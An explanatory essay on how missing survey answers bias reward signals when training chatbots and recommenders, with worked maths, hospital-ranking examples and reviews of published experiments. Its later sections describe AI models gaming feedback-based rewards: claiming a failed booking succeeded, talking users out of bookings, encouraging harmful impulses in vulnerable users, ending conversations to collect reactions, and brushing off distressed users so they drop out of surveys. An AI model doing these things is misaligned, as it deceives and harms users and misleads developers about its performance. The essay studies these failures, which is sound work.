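The most common check compares only response rates. Ghanem and colleagues reviewed published field experiments, and among 77 that had lost at least 1% of their participants, 79% tested for a difference in attrition rates between groups. Only 61% compared baseline characteristics, and most of those comparisons left out the people who had dropped out. Many also tested a long list of characteristics, 17 on average, without accounting for differences that would occur by chance. A developer with thousands of facts about each account could make that mistake on a much larger scale, so it should choose a few relevant characteristics in advance.

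Dropout often does no detectable harm. When Ghanem and colleagues tested 26 outcomes from four published experiments with high attrition, about two thirds passed both tests, and the rest failed only the test for the full group. But these experiments had got through peer review despite their attrition, so harmless cases may be overrepresented among them.

Passing a baseline test is also weaker evidence for a chatbot than for a school programme. If B harmed people at random, regardless of their wellbeing in March, fragile users would make up 30% of every group, including B's respondents. Both tests would pass, but B's respondent mean would still be 0.95 points too high. Ghanem and colleagues explain that, in general, a baseline score can't reveal a cause of dropout that affects only the later score. They suggest adding other characteristics that predict the later outcome. In Progresa, adult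 employment passed the test for the full group when they used only baseline employment, but failed once they added age, marital status and household size.

A March questionnaire could not record that a chatbot would later persuade Karin to resign. Comparing participants at baseline would also tend to miss anxiety or depression that began later, which was associated with dropout in the pandemic survey.

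### Comparisons between hospitals

The National Health Service in England asks patients about their pain and mobility before a hip replacement and about six months after it, then uses the improvement to judge hospitals and pay bonuses. In *Addressing Missing Data in Patient‐Reported Outcome Measures (PROMS)*, Gomes, Gutacker and colleagues (2015) studied nearly 72,000 of these operations at 298 hospitals and other providers. For 48% of patients, the score after surgery or some other information needed to compare hospitals was missing. In some cases the patient hadn't returned a form or the hospital had never handed one out.

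The official method used only patients with complete records. It placed 20 providers in the lowest category, for results too far below the national average to be plausibly due to chance. When Gomes and colleagues filled in the missing scores with plausible values, based on what was known about each patient and hospital, that number rose to 32. The average score after surgery fell from 38.1 to 37.3 on a 48-point scale, which suggests that the missing patients had done somewhat worse.

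Most of the change in the rankings had another cause. Gomes and colleagues also ran the comparison with each provider's observed average unchanged but all of its patients counted, and this alone raised the number of providers flagged as poor from 20 to 32. A poor average based on a few dozen patients could be due to chance, but the same average based on several hundred is much less likely to be. The official figures also left out 19 providers with no usable survey results. So the rise shows that missing answers can keep a poor hospital from being detected, but it is not evidence that they reversed the order of good and bad hospitals.

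The result also depended on the assumption, which nobody could check, that scores were missing at random. Under that assumption, the number in the lowest category was 32. If each extra point on the scale multiplied the odds of answering by about 1.35, that number would rise to 44, and the number in the highest category would fall from 20 to 13. If patients with better results were instead less likely to answer, the number in the lowest category would stay close to 32.

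Under the payment rules, a hospital earned the bonus only if it avoided the lowest category and collected surveys from more than half of its eligible patients. Gomes and colleagues point out that a hospital expecting poor results had little incentive to collect more surveys than required, since a bad average is easier to attribute to chance when the sample is small. They couldn't tell whether any hospital had deliberately limited collection, because poor organisation could also explain the missing surveys.

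Missing answers can also make two different groups look equal. *No difference in patient-reported outcome measures between private and public hospitals*, a Dutch analysis based on 170,150 hip and knee replacements, found no difference large enough to matter to patients. Only 28% to 45% of patients had completed a survey both before and after surgery. The analysis assumed that scores were missing at random, and its authors acknowledge that they could not rule out bias from patients who did not respond. If patients with poor results were less likely to answer in one kind of hospital than in the other, the averages could have hidden a real difference.

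## What the training step does with a missing answer

The training program adjusts the chatbot after every batch of scores, without pausing for anyone to question them, whereas a developer choosing between two finished models can stop to question their averages. If Karin doesn't answer in May, the program needs an instruction for handling her March conversation. It can skip the conversation or enter a constant, the worst possible score, or a score that a second model predicts from what she and the chatbot wrote.

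Karin's life goes well or badly whether or not she reports it. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) formally describes this situation in reinforcement learning, where every action produces a reward but the learner doesn't always observe it. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who gives rewards and then leaves. The learner stops observing rewards, but its task stays the same. While scores are missing, the rule for handling them determines what the program tries to increase, and none of the simple rules makes it try to increase the average over all users.

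### Skipping a conversation also fills in a number

Suppose the program enters a constant $c$ for every missing score. The average it tries to increase is then

$$F_c = E[OY + (1-O)\,c] = c + E[O(Y-c)]$$

Policy-gradient training relies on a standard identity. If a quantity depends on the policy only through the replies, the gradient of its average equals the average of the quantity times $\nabla \log \pi$. The lone $c$ is constant and has no gradient, so

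$$\nabla F_c = E[O(Y-c)\,\nabla \log \pi]$$

A user who didn't answer has $O = 0$ and contributes nothing, while a user who did answer contributes according to how far their score is above or below $c$. The actual update still includes Karin's conversation, with a reward of $c$. But adding the same number to every reward doesn't change the update on average, because the probabilities of all possible replies must sum to one and so can't all rise together.

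If the program skips the conversation instead, it increases the respondent mean $J = E[OY]/E[O]$. The quotient rule gives

$$\nabla J = \frac{E[OY\,\nabla \log \pi] - J\,E[O\,\nabla \log \pi]}{E[O]} = \frac{E[O(Y-J)\,\nabla \log \pi]}{E[O]}$$

This is the gradient for a constant fill with $c = J$, divided by the response rate. Skipping therefore pushes the policy in the same direction as filling every blank with the respondent mean, but with a larger step. The directions match only at that moment, because $J$ changes with the policy while $c$ stays fixed.

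An engineer who skips missing answers may be choosing a fill value without realising it. Karin's update subtracted a baseline $b$ from her score. When every user answers, the choice of baseline doesn't affect the average update. When the program skips the silent users, the average update becomes $E[O(Y-b)\,\nabla \log \pi]$, so the baseline acts as the fill value. Many current methods compute a baseline automatically. GRPO, a widely used method for training language models, draws several replies to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, as *DCPO* (2025) explains. Skipping a reply therefore has the same effect as giving it the mean reward, because in both cases the reply doesn't move the parameters.

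Both objectives can rise without anyone's wellbeing improving. If a user's chance of answering goes up slightly, $F_c$ changes in proportion to $Y - c$, and $J$ changes in proportion to $Y - J$. Each objective rises when someone below its reference value ($c$ or $J$) stops answering, or when someone above it starts. In the invented example, 480 of model A's users answered, with a mean of 6.333. The mean would have been 6.340 if one of the 80 harmed respondents had not answered, or 6.335 if one more of the well users had. An improvement in someone's wellbeing counts only if that person answers.

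### The break-even fill value

In the invented example, A has the higher true mean (6.20 against 5.80), but B has the higher respondent mean. A's respondents contribute 3.04 points per user, and 52% of A's scores are blank. For B, the figures are 2.54 points and 62%. If each blank is filled with $c$, the averages are $3.04 + 0.52c$ for A and $2.54 + 0.62c$ for B.

| Fill value (invented example) | Model A | Model B | Higher average |
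|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.60 | 4.40 | A |
| 5 | 5.64 | 5.64 | Tie |
| 6 | 6.16 | 6.26 | B |

B has more blanks, so a higher fill value helps B more. The two averages are equal at

$$c^* = \frac{E_A[OY] - E_B[OY]}{P_A(O=1) - P_B(O=1)} = \frac{3.04 - 2.54}{0.48 - 0.38} = 5$$

The developer can calculate this break-even value from the survey alone, since it doesn't involve any missing scores. It is a useful warning that the ranking depends on the fill value, but the developer can't use it to determine which ranking is right.

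Even an accurate fill value can give the wrong ranking. Suppose a researcher traced every silent user of both models and found their true average score, which is 5.63 in the example. Entering 5.63 in every blank would wrongly put B ahead, 6.03 to 5.97, because it erases the difference between A's silent users, who average 6.08, and B's, who average 5.26. If the two response rates are equal, changing the fill value doesn't change the gap between the models. In the earlier variation where extra reminders gave both models 480 respondents, B leads by 0.20 points whatever the fill value.

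The value filled in for missing answers determines which way training moves the chatbot. Suppose the chatbot answers a random half of its users in A's manner and the rest in B's. The expected update towards A's manner is proportional to $0.50 - 0.10c$, where $c$ is the fill value, so a fill value of 3 moves the chatbot towards A and a fill value of 6 moves it towards B. Skipping missing answers is equivalent to filling them in with 6.49, the mean among all respondents, so it also moves the chatbot towards B. As B's manner becomes more common, the respondent mean rises towards 6.68, and the equivalent fill value rises with it. The developer would see the reward rise while the true average fell from 6.00 to 5.80.

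More users wouldn't correct this. In *Multi-armed Bandits with Missing Outcome*, Mahrooghi, Moradi and colleagues (2024) study a simpler setting in which a program repeatedly chooses among a few options and learns only from the results of its choices. They measure its regret, the total it loses by not always taking the best option. A good algorithm loses less per choice as it learns. They prove that if an algorithm ignores why outcomes are missing, its regret can grow in proportion to the number of choices, so it keeps making the mistake. In the invented example, a program that settled on B would lose 0.40 points per user for as long as it ran.

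Skipping missing outcomes isn't always so harmful. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Some performance considerations when using multi-armed bandit algorithms*, simulated small clinical trials with two treatments in which outcomes were missing at random. The effect of skipping them depended on how much each algorithm tried both treatments rather than using the one that seemed better. For algorithms that did more trying, filling in a mean reduced the problem. But the simulations didn't cover the case that matters most here, in which people don't answer because they fared badly.

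### What a worst-score fill rewards

Entering the worst score for a missing answer seems like the safe choice, because the chatbot can't gain by driving unhappy users away. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* gives a principled argument for this kind of pessimism. In its example, one path leads to gold bars and another leads to either a snake or a more valuable treasure chest, but the learner can never observe which. A learner that wants the best worst-case guarantee should assume the snake and take the gold. With a survey, the same pessimism gives an observed outcome a higher score than an equally good unobserved one.

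In the invented example, the lowest score is 3. With $c = 3$, a harmed user adds nothing to the objective whether she answers or not, and each well user who answers adds four points to the total. Model A's filled average is 4.60. If A stopped harming the 200 users it harms now, and they answered as often as the other well users, the average would rise to 5.00. If A instead got every user to answer without helping any of them, the average would rise to 6.20, a gain four times as large.

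Setting the fill value $c$ to 0, the bottom of the ten-point scale, makes this worse. A harmed user who reports a 3 then raises the total by three points by answering at all. Ending all of A's harm would raise the average by 0.46 points, while getting everyone to answer would raise it by 3.16.

A worst-score fill also penalises a chatbot when satisfied users leave without answering the survey. Suppose someone gets the help he needed, has a wellbeing score of 7, stops using the chatbot and ignores the survey. The program records a 3. If the chatbot had kept him coming back, left him at 5 and shown him the survey in the app, the program would have recorded a 5. The reward would be two points higher even though his wellbeing was two points lower. This could reverse the ranking that $c = 3$ gets right. If only 280 of A's 800 well users answered, because the others had solved their problems and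 moved on, A's filled average would be 4.12, below B's 4.40.

### Answers that run out of space

Developers already face a version of this choice when they train language models on mathematics and programming. They limit the length of each reply, so a reply may be cut off before it gives a final answer. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026), which compares GRPO with a simpler training method, scores replies cut off at 4,352 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) as wrong, which is a worst-score fill. On problems unlike the training ones, the limit cut off between 20% and 55% of the replies from GRPO-trained models, so the researchers drew no conclusions about which method did better on those problems.

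*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) reports that without any special treatment of cut-off replies, overall accuracy in training rose from the start, but accuracy among the replies that finished fell sharply over the first 100 training steps. The early gain apparently came from more replies finishing. The Skywork team then removed cut-off replies before calculating how much better or worse than average each reply was. Accuracy among the finished replies kept rising, as the gradient for skipping would suggest, but overall accuracy fell and the share of replies that got cut off grew.

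*Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) found a related pattern in a coding model trained with a rule that gives cut-off replies no influence on the update. Reply length grew faster when the rule covered more of the cut-off replies. When it covered all of them, performance rose quickly and then declined. Training was more stable and the final result was better when the rule covered only some of the cut-off replies, and only those that met conditions such as not being repetitive.

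These experiments show that a training rule for missing results can change how many results go missing. The effect on a survey would probably be weaker and slower, because a language model determines the length of its own replies but only indirectly influences whether Karin opens an email two months later.

### Predicting the score from the conversation

A learned predictor can give different silent users different scores. The simplest version is a table of group averages. Mahrooghi and colleagues group users by something on record, such as how long they stayed on a page, and average the observed scores within each group. They then weight each average by the group's full size, including users who gave no score. If scores are missing at random within the groups, this gives the right average for each option, and regret grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of choices. A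 language model that reads the transcript does something similar with much finer groups. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) study the same step more generally, using learned functions to extend rewards from situations where the learner observes them to situations where it doesn't.

Everything depends on whether people with similar transcripts fared similarly whether or not they answered. With enough data, a predictor trained on respondents approaches $E[Y \mid X, O=1]$, where $X$ is whatever information the developer gives it. Its error is the one found earlier for the respondent mean, now within each group of similar users:

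$$E[Y \mid X, O=1] - E[Y \mid X] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(p, Y \mid X)}{E[p \mid X]}$$

If the transcript clearly shows the harm, $Y$ hardly varies among users with similar transcripts, so the covariance is close to zero and the prediction can be right. For example, a user who writes that she lost her savings by following the chatbot's advice will probably report a low score. The predictor can learn this from the few similar users who answered the survey and apply it to those who didn't.

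If the harm appears later, users who are harmed and users who stay well have similar transcripts in March. The predictor learns from the man who asked the same question as Karin and found a better job, so it gives her a similar score. More training data of the same kind would make its estimate of his score more precise but add no information about hers.

Suppose that, in the invented example, a developer fits a separate predictor to each model's respondents, and harmed users answer the survey at the same rate whether or not their harm is visible in the transcripts.

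| Share of harm visible in the transcripts (invented example) | Predicted mean, A | Predicted mean, B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6.20 | 5.80 |
| Half | 6.27 | 6.26 |
| None | 6.33 | 6.68 |

The predictor recovers the true means when all the harm is visible. When none is visible, it reproduces the respondent means, so filling in the blanks gives the same result as skipping them. When half the harm is visible, A's lead almost disappears.

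*Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (2026) used transcripts to score customer service sessions on a five-point satisfaction scale, including the large majority without a returned survey. The 537 surveyed sessions averaged 3.62 and the 8,343 unsurveyed ones 2.91. If those predictions are right, an average from the surveyed sessions alone would be about 0.67 points too high. But the researchers could check the predictions only where customers had left ratings, and those customers were mostly satisfied. Customer service is also a favourable case for predicting satisfaction from transcripts, because someone whose refund didn't arrive often complains during the session.

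A developer could give the predictor later conversations too, including Karin's message in April that she regretted resigning. But if she had closed her account in March, that message wouldn't exist. The predictor would have the least information about people who left early, who are also among those least likely to answer a survey.

### Survey rewards in recommender systems

Companies that recommend videos and articles have used survey answers in training for years. The main historical case is a Google paper, *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender* (2022). Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues trained a recommender with REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method in Karin's example. They wanted to reward it for satisfaction as well as engagement, so the platform asked users to rate items they had recently consumed. Only about 2% of the surveys got a response, and roughly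 one in thousands of recorded interactions had a rating. The researchers thought it would be ineffective to use only the existing ratings, so they trained a predictor to fill in the rest.

*Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the same paper, reports that, across more than two million interactions with survey answers, people who had watched or read the same proportion of an item could differ greatly in how satisfied they were. Because engagement alone wasn't enough, the predictor combined features of the item and the time spent on it with a summary of the user's history and context. It estimated the probability that the user would give 4 or 5 stars out of 5, and the training program multiplied the engagement reward by that probability. If the probability was 0.75 or lower, the reward became zero.

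To keep a bad predictor from misleading the recommender, the researchers began training with engagement rewards alone and added predicted satisfaction only once the predictor was working properly. Most of the survey answers were favourable, possibly because people tend to answer about items they liked, and a poorly trained predictor could have rated everything as satisfying. The researchers therefore gave unfavourable answers three to five times the weight in training. They then adjusted the predictions to match the proportion of favourable answers in the survey. The extra weight helps the predictor tell good items from bad ones, but the overall level of its predictions still comes from the people who answered.

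The live test ran for over a month on randomly assigned traffic, against a recommender that used engagement rewards alone. Five-star answers rose by 0.48%, and one- and two-star answers fell by 1.89%. Because answers were scarce, the researchers relied mainly on a second model that predicted satisfaction for every interaction. By that measure, satisfying engagement rose by 0.23% and unsatisfying engagement fell by 0.93%, both statistically significant. The second model differed from the reward predictor in design and inputs, but both predicted survey answers, so both could be wrong in the same way if respondents were unrepresentative. Dislikes also fell by 1.11% and dismissals by 3.03%. This evidence is more independent because neither behaviour was an input or a target for the reward predictor.

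In 2020, Google researchers Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues reported in *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* that response rates to these surveys rose with satisfaction, which made respondents unrepresentative. They added an output to their predictor that estimated each user's chance of answering, and gave more weight to answers from people who seemed unlikely to respond. In a live test, unsatisfying engagement fell overall. It fell much more among users with the lowest response rates and rose slightly among those with the highest. The reward predictor in the later papers gives extra weight to unfavourable answers, but its training formula doesn't include a weight for the chance of answering.

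Other systems have since used weighting. *USM* (2024) estimates the chance that a user will submit each of several surveys, including ones about sexual and inappropriate content, and weights the answers accordingly. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a one-question survey about how well a video matches the viewer's interests. Meta weights the answers for nonresponse and uses them to train a predictor whose score helps rank videos. The predictor was 71.5% accurate, compared with 59.5% for the earlier rule of thumb. In a test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. Meta still lists reducing bias in survey sampling and delivery as future work.

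Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, went back to training on the answers themselves. Li, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* that separately trained predictors can't keep adapting as new answers arrive. Their system uses separate parameters for satisfaction so that the much more plentiful data on clicks and watch time doesn't overwhelm the survey data. They report higher satisfaction in live tests. But the questionnaire appears on about 0.5% of video views, and under 2% of viewers who see it click on it, which leaves fewer than one answer per 10,000 views. It also appears only after someone has watched seven seconds or half the video, so a viewer who swipes away at once is never asked.

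All of these surveys cover something the user has just watched or recently consumed, so far fewer users leave before answering than would with a survey sent two months after a conversation. Google's formula would also need changing for a chatbot, because it multiplies satisfaction by engagement. The chatbot would get no further reward from a user who got good advice and had no reason to return, however well things turned out.

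## Whether a model could learn to lose its unhappy users

The average score among respondents rises whenever someone who scores below it stops answering. How a chatbot treats people affects who answers, so training on survey scores could favour treating unhappy users in ways that make them drop out. People who raise this worry may mean any of three claims, and each needs different evidence.

The mildest claim is that a biased average misleads developers who are choosing between models, even if no model has learned to lose its unhappy users. In the invented example, model B scored higher than model A because most of B's harmed users didn't answer the survey, though B hadn't been trained to produce that result.

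A stronger claim is that training drifts towards replies that make unhappy users stop answering surveys, without the model planning it. The training program treats good recorded scores the same whether users did well or the unhappy ones stopped responding.

The strongest claim is that a model knowingly drives away distressed users because it has inferred that they are likely to lower its score.

A misleading average doesn't by itself show drift. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on yes-or-no legal questions, with a reward for citations, legal jargon and length. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 55.6% to 65.7%. But the share it answered in the required format fell from 90% to 11%, and accuracy over all 320 test questions fell from 50% to 7%. A developer who looked only at the answered questions would have seen an improvement,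 though an uncertain one because it was based on about 35 answers. The model hadn't learned to drop questions to raise its accuracy, because its reward didn't depend on whether an answer was right or even present. Its replies had grown until they hit the length limit, which cut off the answer at the end.

### When brushing someone off pays

If the program skips users who don't answer, each conversation pushes the policy in proportion to $O(Y-J)$, as derived earlier. For a user who would end at $Y$ and has a chance $p$ of answering, the reply's average push is $p(Y-J)$.

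Suppose survey respondents average 6.3 on the ten-point scale, and a user at 3 writes to the chatbot in distress. If the chatbot helps her, her score rises to 5 and she has a 50% chance of answering the survey. If it dismisses her, she stays at 3 and has a 5% chance of answering.

$$\text{help: } 0.50\,(5-6.3) = -0.65 \qquad \text{brush off: } 0.05\,(3-6.3) = -0.165$$

Both rewards are negative, but if these are the only two replies, they can't both become rarer. Training therefore makes the reply with the less negative reward, brushing her off, more common, although it leaves her two points worse off.

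With the other numbers unchanged, helping would earn the higher reward only if it left her at about 6 or higher, or if at least 20% of brushed-off users answered. If half of them answered, the reward would be −0.65 for helping and −1.65 for brushing her off.

Part of the problem is that the program compares her with all respondents. A 5 is a good result for someone who started at 3, but it is below the overall average, so recording it counts against the reply that produced it. Comparing her only with similar users would help. If the chatbot helped half of them and brushed off the rest, the mean among those who answered would be 4.82. Relative to that mean, the average reward is 0.09 for helping and −0.09 for brushing off.

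GRPO's group average is a reference of this kind. But a real user receives only one reply, so the developer would have to predict the reference score from other people's survey answers.

Even a perfect prediction wouldn't always remove the bias. Suppose a model brushes users off, and 80% of them end up with a wellbeing score of 3 and don't answer the survey. The other 20% end up at 6 because a friend stepped in, and half of them answer. The brushed-off users who answer then average 6, although brushed-off users as a whole average only 3.6. If the users the model helped average 5, training would favour brushing people off, even when it compared users with others just like them.

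### Referrals, warmth and goodbyes

A polite referral wouldn't stand out in transcripts the way open rudeness would. Suppose the chatbot sends the distressed user to a therapist, and only 10% of referred users answer the survey. If therapy works and she ends at 6, the payoff is −0.03. If she faces a six-month waiting list and ends at 4, it is −0.23. Both are better than the −0.65 for helping her in the chat, so training would make referrals more common whether or not they helped. Developers want chatbots to refer people in some of these conversations, so they might well see the increase as progress.

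A model could also increase its reward by making contented users more likely to answer. Suppose a user at 7.5 has a 30% chance of answering, for a payoff of 0.36. If extra warmth raised his chance to 60%, the payoff would be 0.72. Improving his life by a full point, without changing his chance of answering, would raise the payoff only to 0.66. A policy that flattered contented users and was slightly cold toward unhappy ones would increase its reward from both groups, and most users would have no complaint.

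These routes depend on the chatbot influencing who answers. A survey run outside the product would weaken routes that work by driving people from the app, but a user could still delete the survey invitation because of how the chatbot had treated her.

### Scoring change instead of level

A developer could ask users to rate their wellbeing before the conversation and reward the change in their score. Someone who rose from 3 to 5 would then count as a success.

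| Invented example | Payoff of helping | Payoff of brushing off | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final score, respondent mean 6.3 | 0.50 × (5 − 6.3) = −0.65 | 0.05 × (3 − 6.3) = −0.165 | Brushing off |
| Change from a start of 3, mean change 0.5 | 0.50 × (2 − 0.5) = 0.75 | 0.05 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.025 | Helping |
| Change from a start of 5, mean change 0.5 | 0.50 × (−0.5 − 0.5) = −0.50 | 0.05 × (−2 − 0.5) = −0.125 | Brushing off |

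Change scores fix the problem in the second row. The third row describes a user whose life is getting worse whatever the chatbot does, perhaps because her mother is dying. She starts at 5 and falls to 4.5 with help, or to 3 without it. Help leaves her 1.5 points better off, but the program still records a decline, which counts as worse than a missing response.

Change scores therefore protect people who arrive at a low point and can recover, but fail people who are heading into a bad period. The developer could compare each user's change with the change expected for that user. If people in her situation usually fall by 1.5 points, the rewards become 0.50 for helping her and −0.025 for brushing her off. But the developer would have to know her situation and estimate the usual fall from the people in it who answered the survey. If those who fell furthest didn't answer, the estimate would be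 too small.

### The nearest experiments with language models

A search found no experiment in which a language model learned to make dissatisfied users stop answering surveys, though one may exist. The closest results involve replies cut off by a length limit, where excluding the unfinished replies is analogous to excluding users who don't answer the survey.

In the clearest example, *EasyPPO*, Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 200 programming problems using PPO, a policy-gradient method in which a second network, the critic, predicts the reward and supplies the baseline. When they dropped unfinished replies from the training of both the policy and the critic, the average reward among finished replies rose, but the share of unfinished replies approached 100% and the average reward over all replies stayed low. When the critic is accurate, the gradient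 they derive has the same form as the gradient for skipping a survey answer.

Zhou and colleagues got the highest overall reward of the three methods they compared when they dropped unfinished replies from the policy's training but kept them in the critic's. The critic then predicted a lower reward, so finished replies tended to score above the prediction, which pushed the policy towards finishing. Training still had a burst of unfinished replies near step 160. The method can't be applied directly to surveys because it relies on unfinished programs still receiving a score, and there is no score from users who don't respond.

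The Skywork team, whose model showed the same pattern, called it "a form of reward hacking", meaning that a system raises its reward without doing what its designers wanted. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* found that when the researchers later allowed replies of up to about 32,000 tokens, so that few ran out of space, the model trained without its unfinished replies was no more accurate than one trained with them. The earlier gain in accuracy among finished replies had not made the model better at mathematics.

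Dropping unfinished replies isn't always harmful. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), it stabilised training and improved results in an early stage with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. Penalising unfinished replies at that stage added a good deal of noise, which may be why dropping them helped. In the last stage, with a limit of about 32,000, the model did better and wrote more concisely when unfinished replies were penalised. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) also found clear benefits from dropping them at a limit of 8,000 tokens, but longer replies at 20,000.

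### Experiments with user feedback

Unfinished replies involve no users. In the main historical experiment on user feedback, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model by today's standards, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

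In one task, users asked for help with a booking, the booking tool failed, and users who heard about the error tended to give bad ratings. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. The researchers then used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The lying stopped, but the model learned to talk users out of booking at all, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. This resembles losing an unhappy user, because the model prevented the event that would have led to a bad rating. But the ratings were immediate, and the experiment didn't study users who don't answer.

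The same experiments show that such behaviour can be limited to a few users. In conversations resembling therapy, the researchers made only 2% of users likely to reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from their background information and encouraged their harmful impulses, while treating everyone else properly. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language didn't change. A chatbot could learn in the same way to be curt only with people in distress, and a developer who tested it on ordinary questions wouldn't notice.

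In later work with real users, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training Meta's chatbot partly on the heart reactions that people can add to its messages. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one. The researchers trained a model on a million examples to predict these reactions, and used its output as a reward alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the most strongly trained version received 28% more hearts than the baseline.

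That version also said goodbye more often, with the share of replies containing "bye" rising from 0.72% to 2.8%. It sometimes ended conversations for no reason, and it asked about half as many follow-up questions. People often leave a heart as they sign off, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one, so the predictor had learned to score farewells highly. The chatbot's behaviour towards real users changed because of a pattern in when people respond, rather than in how well it served them.

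Unlike in the distressed-user example, though, silence counted against the chatbot, because Han and colleagues recorded a message without a heart as a zero, which amounts to a worst-score fill. One side effect was that the predictor marked down proper refusals, since people rarely send a heart to a chatbot that has just refused a request.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the development of chat models for a live product, reports a case closer to users skipping a rating. Users often didn't rate an early clarifying question but did rate the concrete answer that followed. Models trained to predict a thumbs-up therefore scored long answers above clarifying questions. The missing ratings caused this bias even though the users who skipped them had no complaint about the question. The developers concluded that such predictors were unsuitable as a direct training reward, but kept them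 as one of several scores for ranking candidate replies.

### Whether the signal is too weak

A sceptic can reasonably object that training on a delayed survey would be too noisy to teach a chatbot something as subtle as losing its unhappy users. The chatbot could learn this only if a conversation affects whether the user answers weeks later, enough surveys come back, and the training program credits the right conversation. The chatbot would also have to brush people off occasionally to begin with, since training can only reinforce what it sometimes does.

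The number of conversations needed depends mostly on how much a single conversation affects the user. In the first invented case, if other events spread people's scores around the stated averages with a standard deviation of 2, about 50 conversations of each kind would bring the difference in reward to twice its standard error. If the reply had only a hundredth of that effect, it would take hundreds of thousands. A large developer has that many conversations, but the effect would have to compete with everything else that training was changing.

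Williams and colleagues found some support for the sceptic. When they tried to optimise feedback over conversations of up to ten steps, training was so unstable that harmful behaviour didn't clearly increase beyond what they saw with one or two steps. Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals, such as whether users return, can be much harder to predict from a reply than hearts are. Answers to a survey six weeks later are surely even harder to predict.

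But developers who want a usable reward will try to strengthen the signal. Han and colleagues turned a reaction to one message in a thousand into a training signal. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) goes further by predicting several user behaviours at several known delays, which also lets developers see which behaviour a policy is exploiting. If developers used a predictor to score every user, whether or not they answered the wellbeing survey, the incentive in the distressed-user example would largely disappear, except where the transcript didn't show who had come to harm.

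If the survey signal is too weak for the chatbot to learn which replies silence people, it may also be too weak for it to learn which replies help them. In the invented case, helping users would score 1.0 higher than brushing them off if half of each group answered, but it scores 0.485 lower with the actual response rates. Those two effects are of similar size, so a program sensitive enough to detect the benefit of helping people would probably also detect the benefit of silencing them.

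The more serious doubt is about the 5% response rate. If half of helped users answer, and brushing someone off multiplies the odds of silence by only 1.68, as new anxiety did in the pandemic survey, then about 37% of brushed-off users would answer. The average reward for brushing someone off would be −1.23, far worse than the −0.65 for helping.

At that ratio, brushing a user off raises the model's reward only if it harms the user by less than about 0.4 points. Drift towards replies that slightly harm many unhappy users is therefore more plausible than drift towards replies that severely harm a few people. But the ratio comes from people who had no grievance against whoever sent the survey. Someone who blames the chatbot for the loss of her job may be much less willing to answer its maker's questions.

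### Selection between models

Training only on immediate rewards, so that no update depends on who leaves, may not avoid the incentive, as Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) explain in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They distinguish between an incentive that exists and one that a learning program can act on. For example, a news recommender judged on how well it predicts clicks would score higher if its least predictable readers left. If its training includes no information about how its choices affect who comes back, the incentive is still there but hidden, so the program can't act on it.

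Krueger and colleagues then added a second layer of learning that could act on the incentive. They ran 20 simulated recommenders at a time and periodically replaced the least accurate fifth with copies of the most accurate fifth. Readers' interests and the mix of readers both changed faster than without the copying. Among recommenders with the same accuracy, those in the copying scheme had changed their audience more, though only where accuracy was above 60%. The researchers assumed that readers who disliked an article would become less likely to return, so the simulation doesn't show how often this happens in practice. Even so, the results show that selection between systems can reward an effect that no individual system has learned to seek.

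A company that releases whichever chatbot has the highest respondent mean is doing the same kind of selection. If one version happens to lose more unhappy users, the company releases it and builds the next version from it. This can happen even if nobody at the company wants it and no single training update uses the survey.

Whether losing a user is good or bad for a system depends on how its designers add up the results. *Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits* (2022) studies a model of recommendation in which a user can leave for good after poor suggestions. It shows that a recommender that always makes the same kind of suggestion can then miss out on reward in proportion to the number of users it serves. A user who leaves provides no more rewards, so a recommender designed to maximize the total has an incentive to keep people. Averaging over respondents removes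 that incentive, because a user who leaves is dropped from both the total and the count it is divided by.

Economists have documented similar behaviour in institutions, where it may be deliberate. David Figlio, in *Testing, Crime and Punishment* (2006), found that Florida schools punished low-scoring pupils more harshly than high-scoring ones for similar offences, and that the difference grew around the time of the state tests, which a suspended pupil could miss. Julie Cullen and Randall Reback (2006) found that some Texas schools exempted more weak pupils from testing when this could improve the school's rating. In American job-training centres, Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke (2004) found that staff timed trainees' official exits to improve the centre's measured results. Each institution had some control over who counted or when. A chatbot has far less control over a survey, but trial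 and error in training can lead it to an advantage that a head teacher would have to think of.

### Whether the model would know

To lose unhappy users knowingly, a model would need some understanding of the survey, what happens to blank answers, and which users are likely to report a low score. It could learn the first two from published descriptions of its training and infer the third from the conversation. None of the experiments above shows a model combining all three.

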